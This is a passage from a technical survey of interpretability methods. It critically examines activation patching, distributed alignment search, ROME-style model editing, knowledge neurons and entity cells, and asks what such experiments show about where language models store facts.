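This calculation leaves the remaining direction at less than half its original length, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Rescaling restores the full effect, although Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that it would make the apparent illusion larger. The rescaled direction is (0, 2, 1)/√5, and patching along it gives 5. The illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 leaves the same remainder after rescaling, so it passes too. Without rescaling, it keeps 40% of its effect, which is more than the genuine direction does. Wu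 and colleagues are right that the test can't be trusted in this network, but for a different reason than the one they give. The network has only one output, so every direction that affects it has the same remainder after rescaling. The test is more informative in GPT-2, whose MLP has 768 outputs, and the comparison with the whole MLP activation doesn't depend on the test.

Wu and colleagues also question the experiments. They read the MLP patch as a failure to find anything because it changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. They point out that a patch could remove half of the model's lead by lowering a probability from 50.5% to 50.25%. But GPT-2's average lead was about 3.5 logits, or odds of 33 to 1, so removing nearly half of it is a substantial effect for a single component. Their criticism of the factual experiment is stronger, because Makelov and colleagues trained each direction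 on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Training may therefore have produced a direction that only returns the other prompt's answer.

The deeper disagreement is about how to describe the network. In the two-entry example, let p and q be an activation's components along (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2. The dormant entry equals (p − q)/√2. Both p and q vary with the landmark, but they are equal on all ordinary text, so their effects on the output cancel. We can therefore describe the same activations either as an ignored entry and a dormant one, or as two signals that cancel unless a patch changes one of them.

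Makelov and colleagues find it implausible that so many MLPs would contain signals that cancel perfectly. Wu and colleagues regard such structure as a fact about the network that interpretability methods should be able to discover. The remaining dispute is whether structure that the model cannot use on any input counts as the model's own. An effect claim is true on either view. A carrying claim is about the unedited model, where, on both views, the difference between the landmarks does not affect what this layer contributes to the output.

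### When part of an activation does more than the whole

It is also odd that, in the example, patching one direction changes the output more than patching the whole activation. This is common in published results. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median DAS score is two to three times the score for patching the whole activation. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) ask whether this excess comes from the network or from the training method.

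They prove that if we split an activation into perpendicular parts and patch each one separately, the effects sum to the effect of patching the whole activation. Like attribution, this is a first-order result. In the example, patching along (1, 1)/√2 raises the score for "Paris" by 10, patching along (1, −1)/√2 lowers it by 10, and patching the whole activation leaves it unchanged. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole activation only if the remaining parts have an opposing effect.

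The possible excess depends on two vectors. Let Δ be the difference between the source and base activations, and let w be the gradient of the output. Patching the whole activation has the effect w · Δ, and patching along a direction d of length 1 has the effect (w · d)(d · Δ). For a single pair of prompts, the largest effect that any one direction can have is

½ (w · Δ + ‖w‖ ‖Δ‖)

In the example, Δ = (2, 0) and w = (0, 10), so the maximum is ½ (0 + 20) = 10, which the illusory direction achieved. In general, if the angle θ between w and Δ is less than 90 degrees, the maximum is ½ (1 + 1/cos θ) times the effect of the whole. This factor is 1.5 at 60 degrees and about 3.4 at 80 degrees. Large angles are normal in a space with thousands of dimensions, so a direction can usually have a much larger effect than the whole.

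DAS normally uses an objective that keeps rewarding a higher probability for the predicted answer, so it favours directions that push this probability as high as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this on the last activation before the output, where patching the whole activation has the same effect as replacing the prompt. On film reviews, the direction DAS found in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 3.0 times as far as replacing the prompt did. Across six small models, this ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8. When they changed only the objective, so that it aimed to match the effect of replacing the prompt, most of the excess disappeared. This held across fourteen models.

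In earlier layers, DAS with the usual objective had a larger effect than whole-activation patching at most of the places tested, including some where patching the whole activation had no significant effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz conclude that a larger effect from a learned direction is not stronger evidence. But a larger effect doesn't show that the direction is useless. Makelov and colleagues' residual-stream direction also had a larger effect than the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%), and it passed their other tests. DAS also beat whole-activation patching in the MIB scores in the previous section, but that comparison is different because the test also penalised changes to other attributes, so replacing the whole activation was bound to do badly.

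SAE features should be less prone to this problem than DAS directions, because SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than changes in the output. Adding a dormant component to a feature's direction would normally make the reconstruction worse. But Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a feature could respond to a useful difference between inputs without identifying the route the model normally uses. Researchers also reintroduce the pressure towards large effects if they search millions of features for the ones whose edits change the output most.

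### Edited activations that never occur naturally

A patch along a dormant direction gives the model an activation that no ordinary text produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that many other edits do too. Suppose natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. Combining the first entry of (1, 0) with the second entry of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin and outside the disc. Swapping entries is guaranteed to stay within the natural region only if that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. Grant and colleagues also found measurable divergence from natural activations in language models for DAS, SAE reconstructions and edits that add the average difference between two groups of activations.

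Much of this divergence may be *harmless*. If an activation moves in a direction that has no effect on later layers, the output does not change. Later layers may also use only part of the information in a feature, such as whether its value is positive. Replacing a value of 3 with a value of 1 could then create a combination of features that never occurs naturally without changing the output.

Divergence is *pernicious* when it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave silent. Grant and colleagues illustrate this with a small network that distinguishes class A from class B. One of its units computes

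ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

Class A has the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and class B has (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs 0 on all four. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the difference between the class averages, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). This changes (0, 0, 1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the unit now outputs 0.5. The network then classifies the activation as A, as the experimenter predicted, but only because of a unit that is never active on a real member of class A. Moving the edited activation back into the region spanned by natural A activations removes the effect.

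An edit can also look harmless in every test an experimenter runs and still change the network's behavior on other inputs. In an extended version of this network, a signal from the context normally has to exceed 1 before the network gives a third answer, C. After the edit, the signal only has to exceed 0.75. An experimenter who tested only signals below 0.75 would miss this change.

Grant and colleagues stress that whether divergence is harmful depends on the claim being made. An engineer who wants to control a model may not care which pathway an edit uses, but someone explaining the unedited model does. This is relevant to the Dallas experiment because the researchers set the Texas features to negative values, which SAE-style features never take naturally.

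As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues added a term to DAS training that pulls each edited activation towards the average of natural activations with the intended values. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced divergence without lowering interchange accuracy. Hidden pathways could still be active, however, and the paper doesn't provide a general way to tell harmful divergence from harmless divergence.

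### Planting hidden pathways

Edits that work by an unusual route are hard to study in an ordinary model because nobody knows which edits those are. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt. After each successful edit, the researchers could switch the pathways off and see whether the edit still worked.

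On a task where the model had to choose "he" or "she", edits that succeeded through a planted pathway tended to produce activations closer to natural ones than edits that succeeded genuinely. As a result, two common distance measures, which might be expected to flag unnatural edits, did worse than chance at picking out the successes that depended on the planted pathway.

DAS readily used the planted pathways. Three of the four types of pathway activated later neurons in ways that never occur on ordinary prompts. When Liu and Chen trained DAS with one of these three types present, the pathway supplied more than half of the model's preference for the predicted pronoun in 81–100% of successes. On a subject-verb agreement test, the share of such successes was at most 7% in GPT-2 small, where the natural signal was strong, but as high as 76% in Qwen2.5-7B. Penalizing unnatural activity in later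 layers during training reduced the share on the pronoun task from nearly all successes to under 5%, though Liu and Chen tried this only on GPT-2.

These numbers measure what DAS does when a convenient pathway exists, not how often ordinary models have one. To investigate that, Liu and Chen restricted later neurons in the unmodified models to their natural ranges and checked whether the edits still worked. For standard edits, including ordinary DAS, at most 0.8% of successes relied heavily on activity outside those ranges. The main exception was a version of DAS barred from using the most obvious directions. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of that version's successes on subject–verb agreement relied on such activity.

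The low rate is only partly reassuring. In the models with planted pathways, the same check detected 80–94% of the misleading successes when individual neurons left their natural ranges, but at most 2.6% when only the combination of values was unnatural. Liu and Chen also edited the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues had expected fewer illusions than among MLP neurons.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

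The edits discussed so far follow straight directions. Some researchers now allow a more flexible *alignment map*, a reversible function that converts an activation into new variables. They swap one of these variables and convert the result back. The nonlinear methods that improved on the original MIB results work this way. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if the map is unrestricted, a perfect match is almost no evidence about the network.

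A lookup table shows why. Suppose a model correctly answers four questions about which city and which country the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum are in. The table labels the activation for each question with the landmark and with what was asked, city or country. To swap the landmark in "Eiffel Tower, country", we look up the activation for "Colosseum, country" and substitute it in the model, which answers "Italy" as predicted. Every swap succeeds, even if the four activations are as unrelated as random vectors, because the table supplies all the structure relating them.

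The theorem extends this to any algorithm, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer, so the map can tell which input it has.
- In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output. If a swap calls for a combination of values that no input has, the map can choose any activation that gives the required answer.
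- The network has enough layers and neurons to give each of the algorithm's variables a place in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. For example, Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost certainly meet the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. But the theorem shows only that a suitable map exists, and training might never find it.

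In practice, training often found such maps. One task was to decide whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, either equal in both pairs or unequal in both. With linear maps, an algorithm that compares each pair separately matched the early layers of a small trained network much better than its third layer. With nonlinear maps, it matched all three layers almost perfectly, so the variables no longer seemed to be located in the early layers. The most flexible maps reached over 80% interchange accuracy even on networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed near 50% for one algorithm, which copies the first object before computing the answer. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to maps that were still not flexible enough.

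They also ran the task with two names on Pythia language models of 31 to 410 million parameters. Nonlinear maps perfectly matched a simple algorithm for the task to untrained models. They also matched it to the two smallest trained models, which can't do the task. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, because it assumes that the network solves the task. A score of 100% therefore doesn't even show that the network can do what the algorithm does.

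### How far the safeguards go

The most direct reply is to allow only linear maps, as standard DAS does. A linear map can't act as an arbitrary lookup table, so the theorem no longer applies. In the largest Pythia model, accuracy with linear maps rose during training roughly in step with the model's own performance, as we would expect if the maps tracked something the model had learned. But the restriction assumes that the model encodes the relevant information linearly, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled way to justify it. Accuracy with their linear maps also sometimes exceeded the model's own accuracy on the task. Linearity doesn't prevent the subspace illusion either, which can occur with a single direction.

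Testing on new cases is a better defence against lookup tables. When Sutter and colleagues trained a nonlinear map on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low, which suggests that the near-perfect scores depended on familiar names. Wu and colleagues say any factual experiment should include this kind of test, which means using new subjects, such as landmarks that were not in the training pairs. But a dormant pathway can work just as well on new cases. Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction worked on new names and sentences, so generalisation doesn't show which route the edit uses.

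Random networks provide a baseline for swaps, as they do for label scores. If a map does equally well on a trained network and an untrained copy, its score is not evidence of anything the network learned. A large gap is more encouraging, but comparing GPT-2 with a fully random network would not reveal the illusion, because the illusory patch relies on later layers that have learned to use name positions. Randomising only the MLP under study is more informative. DAS could find an even stronger direction in that MLP when its weights were random, so DAS's success with the original weights is not evidence that the MLP had learned to represent name position.

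## Whether a fact is stored in a feature or reached through it

Even a swap that works through the model's usual computation is evidence only about activations. A claim that the model stores a fact is about its weights, because the link between the Eiffel Tower and Paris has to persist while the model processes other text.

An MLP neuron is a natural place to look for this link, since a single neuron could respond to the tower and write "Paris". In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that MLPs work like key-value memories, in which a neuron's incoming weights are the *key* and its outgoing weights are the *value*.

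### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, looked for such neurons in BERT. They gave the model sentences with a blank, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored each neuron by

Attr(w) = w̄ ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

where w̄ is the neuron's normal activity on the prompt, P(x) is the probability of the correct answer when the neuron's activity is x, and P′ is the slope of P. They kept the neurons that scored highly on most of several differently worded prompts for the same fact. This left about four *knowledge neurons* per fact.

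Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activity raised it by 31%. When Dai and colleagues instead chose equally small groups of neurons by activity alone, setting them to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5%. The most active neurons were almost as active on random prompts as on prompts that express the fact (2.24 against 2.47), so high activity was a poor indicator of which neurons affected the answer.

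The 29% is less surprising than it looks. If we substitute x = αw̄ in the formula, the integral becomes

Attr(w) = P(w̄) − P(0)

Ablating a single neuron measures exactly how much the probability of the correct answer falls without it. Dai and colleagues had selected neurons whose ablation lowers this probability, so some drop was inevitable. The more informative findings are that four of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons had such a large effect, and that facts with different relations shared almost none of these neurons.

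Dai and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the neurons' outgoing weights, subtracting the old answer's word vector and adding eight times the new answer's. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons. But a random neuron is probably almost inactive on the prompt, so editing its outgoing weights hardly affects the output. An active neuron would pass the new answer to the output whether or not it had stored the old fact. Editing other, equally active neurons would have been a better control.

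### Causal tracing and ROME

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, approached the question through activations and then through weights. Their method for activations, *causal tracing*, compares three runs on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

- In the *clean* run, the model processes the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle".
- In the *corrupted* run, the researchers add random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which usually makes the model's answer wrong.
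- In the *restored* run, they keep the noise but put back one clean activation, at one layer and token position, and measure how much of the probability of "Seattle" returns.

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points.

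This recovery alone is weak evidence about storage, because the restored activation may only identify the prompt's landmark for later layers. Meng and colleagues therefore also tried restoring the activation in one layer while holding the later MLPs at that position to their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then had no effect, while restoring higher layers worked about as well as before. The model's answer evidently depends on how the middle-layer MLPs change the subject's representation. Meng and colleagues proposed that these MLPs recall properties of the subject, and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

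To test this on the weights, they developed an editing method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing). It treats an MLP's second weight matrix, W, as a memory that turns a key k into a value Wk. The key k∗ is the pattern of neuron activity at the subject's last token. The researchers search for a value v∗ that makes the model give the new answer, and then change the matrix to

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, with Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗)

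The matrix C summarises the keys that occur on ordinary text, so that the edit disturbs them as little as possible.

For example, suppose W and C are both the 2 × 2 identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, and the key (1, 2) should now give the value (6, 2).

- The old value is (1, 2), so it falls short of the new one by (5, 0).
- The key's squared length is 1² + 2² = 5, so Λ = (5, 0)/5 = (1, 0).
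- The edited matrix has the rows (2, 2) and (0, 1), and it turns (1, 2) into (6, 2) as required.
- It still turns the key (2, −1), which is at right angles to the edited one, into (2, −1).

On a set of deliberately false facts, ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one in nearly every case, and in 96% of cases with reworded prompts. For related subjects whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more likely than the false one in 78% of cases before the edit and 75% after.

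ROME therefore changes the model's answers about one subject, across different wordings, with little effect on its answers about similar subjects. Meng and colleagues took this to confirm that MLPs in the middle layers store facts. But v∗ comes from a search for any output that produces the new answer, and Makelov and colleagues pointed out that such an edit can change the model's answer even if the layer never stored the fact.

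### Why a successful edit does not locate a fact

If editing works by overwriting a stored fact, it should work best in the layers where causal tracing finds that fact. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this prediction on 652 facts that the language model GPT-J gets right and found no such pattern. In layer 6, the layer usually edited with the ROME method in this model, the correlation between the tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13). The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

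They also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The tracing effect explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. That maximum came from a task designed to resemble causal tracing, in which the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise in the subject.

The ROME result is partly a ceiling effect. ROME's average score was above 96% in every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. The ceiling is also a problem for using editing to find facts, because if an edit works in nearly every layer, its success in one layer can't show that the fact was there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, although only some do. In their view, tracing shows where activations carry the information, while editing shows where an intervention best changes the output.

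Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, found a similar problem with attention heads. Earlier researchers had used probes to choose 16 of the 1,024 heads in a 7-billion-parameter model, then edited those heads to make its answers more truthful. The original, simple edit worked much better on the chosen heads than on random ones. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads, the random sets often did just as well. They also tested 24 heads individually. For five of these, editing the single head worked about as well as fine-tuning the whole model, although none of the five had high probe accuracy. Truthfulness is a broad behaviour, and it may be easier to induce from many places than a specific fact is. Still, the result suggests that the harder researchers search for an effective edit, the less they can infer from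 its success about the place they edited.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, ask whether what these methods edit should be called a fact. They used ROME to make GPT-2 XL complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but the edited model still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". Another edit made the model recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain".

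Niu and colleagues also applied the knowledge-neuron method to grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", about as cleanly as the method finds neurons for facts. Suppressing such neurons shifted the probabilities but reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word. They conclude that MLPs store patterns of word use, which people can often interpret but which aren't knowledge.

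That conclusion goes further than the experiments. In the Canada and toothache examples, an edit failed, and the original model may have stored the two directions, or the two wordings, as separate associations. Meng and colleagues say that ROME's edits work in only one direction, so changing both directions takes two edits. Unedited models can have the same limitation. Berglund and colleagues found in 2024 that models trained on "A is B" often fail to infer "B is A". The examples better support a narrower conclusion, that a model may have no single record of Canada's capital that it uses to answer every question about it. The grammar result shows that the method is not specific to facts, but the neurons it finds for a fact could still help to store it.

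### Entity cells

Researchers studying knowledge neurons looked for neurons tied to one fact. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons tied to one person, place or thing, whatever the question about it. They call these neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron in the brain that responds to one particular person. Their main experiments covered 200 popular entities in Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers and about half a million MLP neurons.

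To find the cell for Barack Obama, they recorded every neuron's activity at the last token of his name in prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama". They expressed each activity as z, the number of standard deviations above the neuron's average on 399 generic prompts. Each neuron's *stability score* is

S = (mean of z)² / (standard deviation of z)

with a tiny constant added to the denominator. The neuron with the highest score is the candidate cell. If a neuron has z-values of 9 and 11 on two prompts, the mean is 10, the standard deviation is 1 and the score is 100. With values of 5 and 15, the mean is the same but the score is only 20.

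The score is less reliable with few prompts, and Yona and colleagues used only two per entity. A neuron with z-values of 0.99 and 1.01 also scores 100, although it is barely more active than usual. Among half a million neurons, some will have such similar values by chance. But other results suggest that chance did not produce most of the cells. For 190 of the 200 entities, the method chose the same neuron in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the chat-tuned version, as in the base model. It also usually chose the same neuron for misspellings of Obama's name, for "FBI" and its full form, and for "Paris" written in several scripts. In the base model, 99% of the cells were in layers 0 to 5.

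Yona and colleagues then tested the cells by *negative ablation*, which multiplies a cell's activity by a factor that can go below zero. With a factor of −3, the score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump, the control, stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 cells, suppressing the cell impaired recall of its own entity without generally disrupting the model.

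They describe this as evidence that the cells are necessary. But if a cell normally contributes 1 unit, ordinary ablation removes 1, whereas multiplying its output by −3 removes 4 and leaves the residual stream pointing away from the entity. The model might work without the cell and still fail when the cell writes the opposite of its usual output. The result is therefore good evidence for a specific effect, but weaker evidence that the cell is necessary.

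The injection test asks whether a cell can replace the name. For the entities whose cells had passed, the researchers took two questions each, 262 in all, and replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" At the position of the X, they set the activation to an average over entities and then raised the activity of one cell. An answer counted as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. By this standard, the model could answer 109 of the questions when it saw the real name, and the researchers report injection on those:

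| What the model received in place of the name | Correct answers out of 109 |
|---|---|
| The average entity only | 1.8% |
| The average entity and another entity's cell | 1.8% |
| The average entity and the right cell | 63.3% |

Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths, up to 200 times the natural difference from the average, and reported the best one for each entity. They acknowledge that this could make the results too optimistic, but it can't explain the gap. Nine independent attempts, each with a 1.8% chance of success, would produce at least one success only about 15% of the time. The high strengths are a more serious limitation, because they may take the model far from anything it computes on ordinary text. The test shows that one neuron can direct the model to facts about an entity, but not how much the model relies on that neuron when it reads the name.

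The Instruct version gave similar results, with 123 cells passing the ablation test. The evidence was weaker in the other five models. In Qwen3-8B, the cells were again mostly in early layers, but their effects were less consistent. For the remaining four, the table counts an injection as successful if it restored at least 30% of the probability that the answer had with the real name, and beat both controls by a set margin:

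| Model | Cells that passed ablation, out of 200 | Of those, cells that passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

OLMo's cells passed the injection test about as often as Qwen's, but suppressing a cell in OLMo also affected the control entity. The other models may spread an entity's identity over several neurons, which a search for single neurons would miss.

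### Point of access or store of facts

Yona and colleagues regard an entity cell as a way to reach facts stored elsewhere in the model. The main reason is that a neuron always adds the same vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activity. The Obama cell adds this same vector whether the question is about his wife or his birthplace, so other parts of the model have to produce the right answer to each. A neuron that stored only the fact about his wife should have no effect on questions about his birthplace.

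The neurons' early position and their response to different forms of a name fit this reading. Some entities also share a neuron. The same one ranked highest for Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid, and another ranked highest for Troy and Helen of Troy. A neuron that helps to recognise the word "Madrid" would be useful for questions about both the city and the club, but stored facts about the city would be of little use for questions about the club.

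But the argument isn't conclusive, because one vector can hold many attributes. The Obama cell could write a sum of directions for "married to Michelle", "born in Hawaii" and "Democrat", and later layers might only have to select one. The cell's outgoing weights would then store several facts at once. Three results would support this alternative:

- The injection still works when researchers hold all later MLPs at the X to the values they had without it, as in Meng and colleagues' test. The answer would then have to come from the cell's output, or from whatever attention heads can make of it.
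- A simple readout, trained on other people, finds Obama's wife in the cell's output vector.
- Removing one direction from the cell's outgoing weights changes the model's answer about his wife and leaves his birthplace alone.

Testing more questions would also help. With only two per entity, a cell that restored one kind of fact might look like one that gives access to facts in general. Yona and colleagues optimised a vector to change the model's answer about Obama's wife and preserve six other facts about him, and adding it at the cell's layer did change the answer. But they report only this one case, and they found the vector by optimisation, so the result doesn't show that the layer had stored the marriage.

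Even a feature that only provides access to facts stores something. Recognising "FBI" and "Federal Bureau of Investigation" as the same organisation requires linking both names to one identity, and a neuron that responds to both and writes the same vector for each could store that link in its weights. This would not show that the neuron also stores the FBI's founding date.

### The same fact in different kinds of question

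If entity cells only give access to facts, we still need to know what they give access to. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, argue against the view that the model consults a single record of each fact however someone asks about it. They compared question formats, which they call *tasks*, such as completing a sentence, answering an open question, choosing from a list and judging whether a statement is true.

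Their first experiment followed 230 facts through 105 saved versions of OLMo-3-7B from different points in its training. If all tasks drew on one record, a fact that the model could retrieve in one task should be available in every other task it had learned to do. In symbols,

E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, t̄), E(·, t))

where E(f, t) is the point in training at which the model first retrieves fact f in task t, E(f, t̄) is the earliest point at which it retrieves f in any other task, and E(·, t) is the point at which it becomes competent at task t. For example, if the model first names the capital of France in an open question at step 90,000 and becomes competent at multiple choice at step 99,000, it should pick Paris from a list by step 99,000.

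The prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 testable fact-task pairs. For a 32-billion-parameter model, it failed for 50.3%.

These failures are weaker evidence than they seem, because Elhelo and colleagues count the model as competent at a task once it retrieves a quarter of the facts. At that point, the model can still fail to retrieve up to three quarters of the facts, even if it has a single record of each and is just learning the task slowly. Elhelo and colleagues also used a statistical test that doesn't depend on this threshold to check whether the log-probability of a correct answer is the sum of a term for the fact and a term for the task. The test rejected this additive model at every point in training, and in the final model the interaction between fact and task explained 23% of the variance.

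But a single record could also produce an interaction. Suppose the model knows one fact well and another poorly, and a harder task lowers the log-odds of both answers by 2. The probability of the well-known answer might fall from 99.3% to 95.3%, and the probability of the other from 73.1% to 26.9%. The log-probabilities would then fall by 0.04 and 1.00, so the test would show an interaction even though the task lowered the log-odds of both answers equally.

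### Separate parameters for separate tasks

The more direct evidence comes from the weights of four other models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. For each fact and task, Elhelo and colleagues trained a *mask*, which selects a small set of MLP neurons and attention heads. Training rewarded masks that met three conditions and selected as few components as possible:

- *Necessity*: setting the selected components to zero should bring the model's performance on that fact in that task down to chance.
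- *Sufficiency*: the researchers replace the subject with a meaningless string, so that "France" becomes "xx", and copy in the selected components' activations from the original prompt. The model should then give the correct answer again.
- *Specificity*: neither edit should affect the same fact in other tasks, or other facts in the same task.

They measured sufficiency as the share of lost accuracy that the copied activations restored. If accuracy is 95% on the original prompt, 5% without the subject and 77% after copying, the copied activations restored (77 − 5)/(95 − 5), or 80%, of the lost accuracy.

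For countries' official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing the selected components lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and task by 29% to 89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other facts in the same task, changed by at most 8%. Copying the activations restored 69% to 102% of the lost accuracy on the target. Results for the other relations and models followed the same pattern.

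A learned mask could create this separation instead of discovering it. The training penalises any mask that affects other tasks, and in the main experiment it also prevented each mask from reusing components from an earlier mask for the same fact. In response, Elhelo and colleagues evaluated the masks on new wordings and, for specificity, on facts they had not used in training. They also retrained the masks without the ban on reusing components, and the sets for the same fact in two tasks still shared only about 5% of their neurons, compared with 0.4% expected by chance. Finally, they argue that a single record with a separate readout for each task would behave differently, because damaging the record should affect the fact in every task and damaging a readout should affect every fact in its task.

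These checks rule out simple overfitting, but the second is less independent than it looks. Even without the bar, training still penalised masks that affected other tasks, so it steered them away from anything the tasks share. A small example shows how far this could go. Suppose four neurons contribute to the score for "Paris" in two tasks:

| Neuron | Contribution when completing a sentence | Contribution in multiple choice |
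|---|---|---|
| a | 2 | 1 |
| b | 2 | −1 |
| c | 1 | 2 |
| d | −1 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |

Removing a and b lowers the completion score from 4 to 0 and leaves the multiple-choice score at 4, because their contributions to that score cancel. Removing c and d does the reverse. The two sets have no neuron in common and pass all three tests perfectly, yet every neuron contributes to both tasks. A useful control would divide the wordings of a single task into two arbitrary groups and train a mask for each. If those masks separated just as well, the separation would be weak evidence of a difference between the tasks.

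Elhelo and colleagues also tested the masks on *chain-of-thought* answers, in which the model writes out its reasoning first. In Gemma 2 9B, removing the components for one task lowered accuracy on that task's questions about landmarks by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Removing the components for a different task lowered accuracy more for reasoned answers (11% to 31%) than for direct ones (at most 8%). They conclude that reasoning draws on the components for several tasks. But they trained the masks only on direct answers, to lower accuracy on one task and preserve it on the others. They did not train for either effect on reasoned answers, which could explain much of the difference.

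Even if the model's components are less neatly divided among tasks than the masks suggest, researchers can remove the model's ability to give a fact in one format and leave the same fact available in another. Testing an edit on only one kind of question therefore can't show that the fact is gone.

### Several layers and several routes

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, used one kind of question to investigate which layers have to process the subject's name. They used 2,000 prompts, such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", for each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B.

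They first froze the activation at the name after a given layer, so that no later layer could change it. On average, the model could still answer "German" when they froze it after layer 4.6 of 32 in Llama and layer 8.0 of 36 in Qwen. They then bypassed as many of the earlier layers as they could. A bypassed layer received the activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates, and each remaining layer received the output of the previous remaining one. The layers they could not bypass form a *minimal path*.

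These paths averaged 5.9 steps in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen, counting the name's starting vector as a step. About 79% of Qwen's paths skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% of Llama's, so "non-contiguous" in the title describes Qwen better. The last activation on a path was often not enough by itself. When Hochman and colleagues supplied it to all later layers but used the Bill Gates activations in all earlier layers, Llama failed in 44.5% of cases and Qwen in 56%. In those cases, later tokens also needed information from the name's intermediate activations.

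When the search continued to the final layer, it found a different path for 80.1% of the prompts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These paths were longer and ended much later, around layer 14 in Llama and layer 18 in Qwen. For about a third of the prompts, the beginning of one path worked with the end of the other.

Hochman and colleagues conclude that models store facts redundantly and spread them over several layers. The evidence for spreading is ambiguous, because a layer can be indispensable without holding any of the fact. For example, to get from "Angela Merkel" to "German", one layer might combine the parts of the name, another might supply the language, and a third might convert the result into a form that attention can read. Hochman and colleagues list similar roles. All three layers would be necessary even if only the second held the link to German.

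The 80% figure also overstates the evidence for redundancy. The study counted any path that differed from the original as an alternative, so two paths for the same fact could share the one layer that holds the link. If they had no layer in common, the model would have to hold the link in at least two places. Hochman and colleagues also say it is unclear whether the model uses the later paths when nobody intervenes. It might use them only after damage, as in self-repair, or never.

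The study offers an explanation for the results of Hase and colleagues. If an answer depends on a series of steps, an edit can change the answer by interfering with any of them, including one that only prepares the name for retrieval.

### "The feature that contains the fact"

In these three studies from 2026, Yona and colleagues examined single neurons, Elhelo and colleagues examined sets of neurons and attention heads, and Hochman and colleagues examined whole layers. None of them used SAE features, but their results make it hard to take the phrase "the feature that contains the fact" literally.

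The phrase "the feature that contains the fact" implies that there is only one such feature. The alternative paths and the separate masks both suggest that a model may be able to reach a fact in more than one way, although neither proves that it holds several copies. "The fact" implies that the same content answers every question about it, but a model can lose an answer in one format and keep it in another. "Contains" implies that the feature stores the fact, when it may only provide access to it. For example, an entity cell can restore the answer to a question about Obama's wife when his name is missing. This is about as strong as evidence from a single unit gets, but the cell may still hold nothing about her.

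An SAE feature has no weights of its own in the model. If one feature represents the Eiffel Tower and a later one represents "in Paris", both could pass a swap test even if the link between them is stored in the weights of an MLP that reads the first and writes the second.

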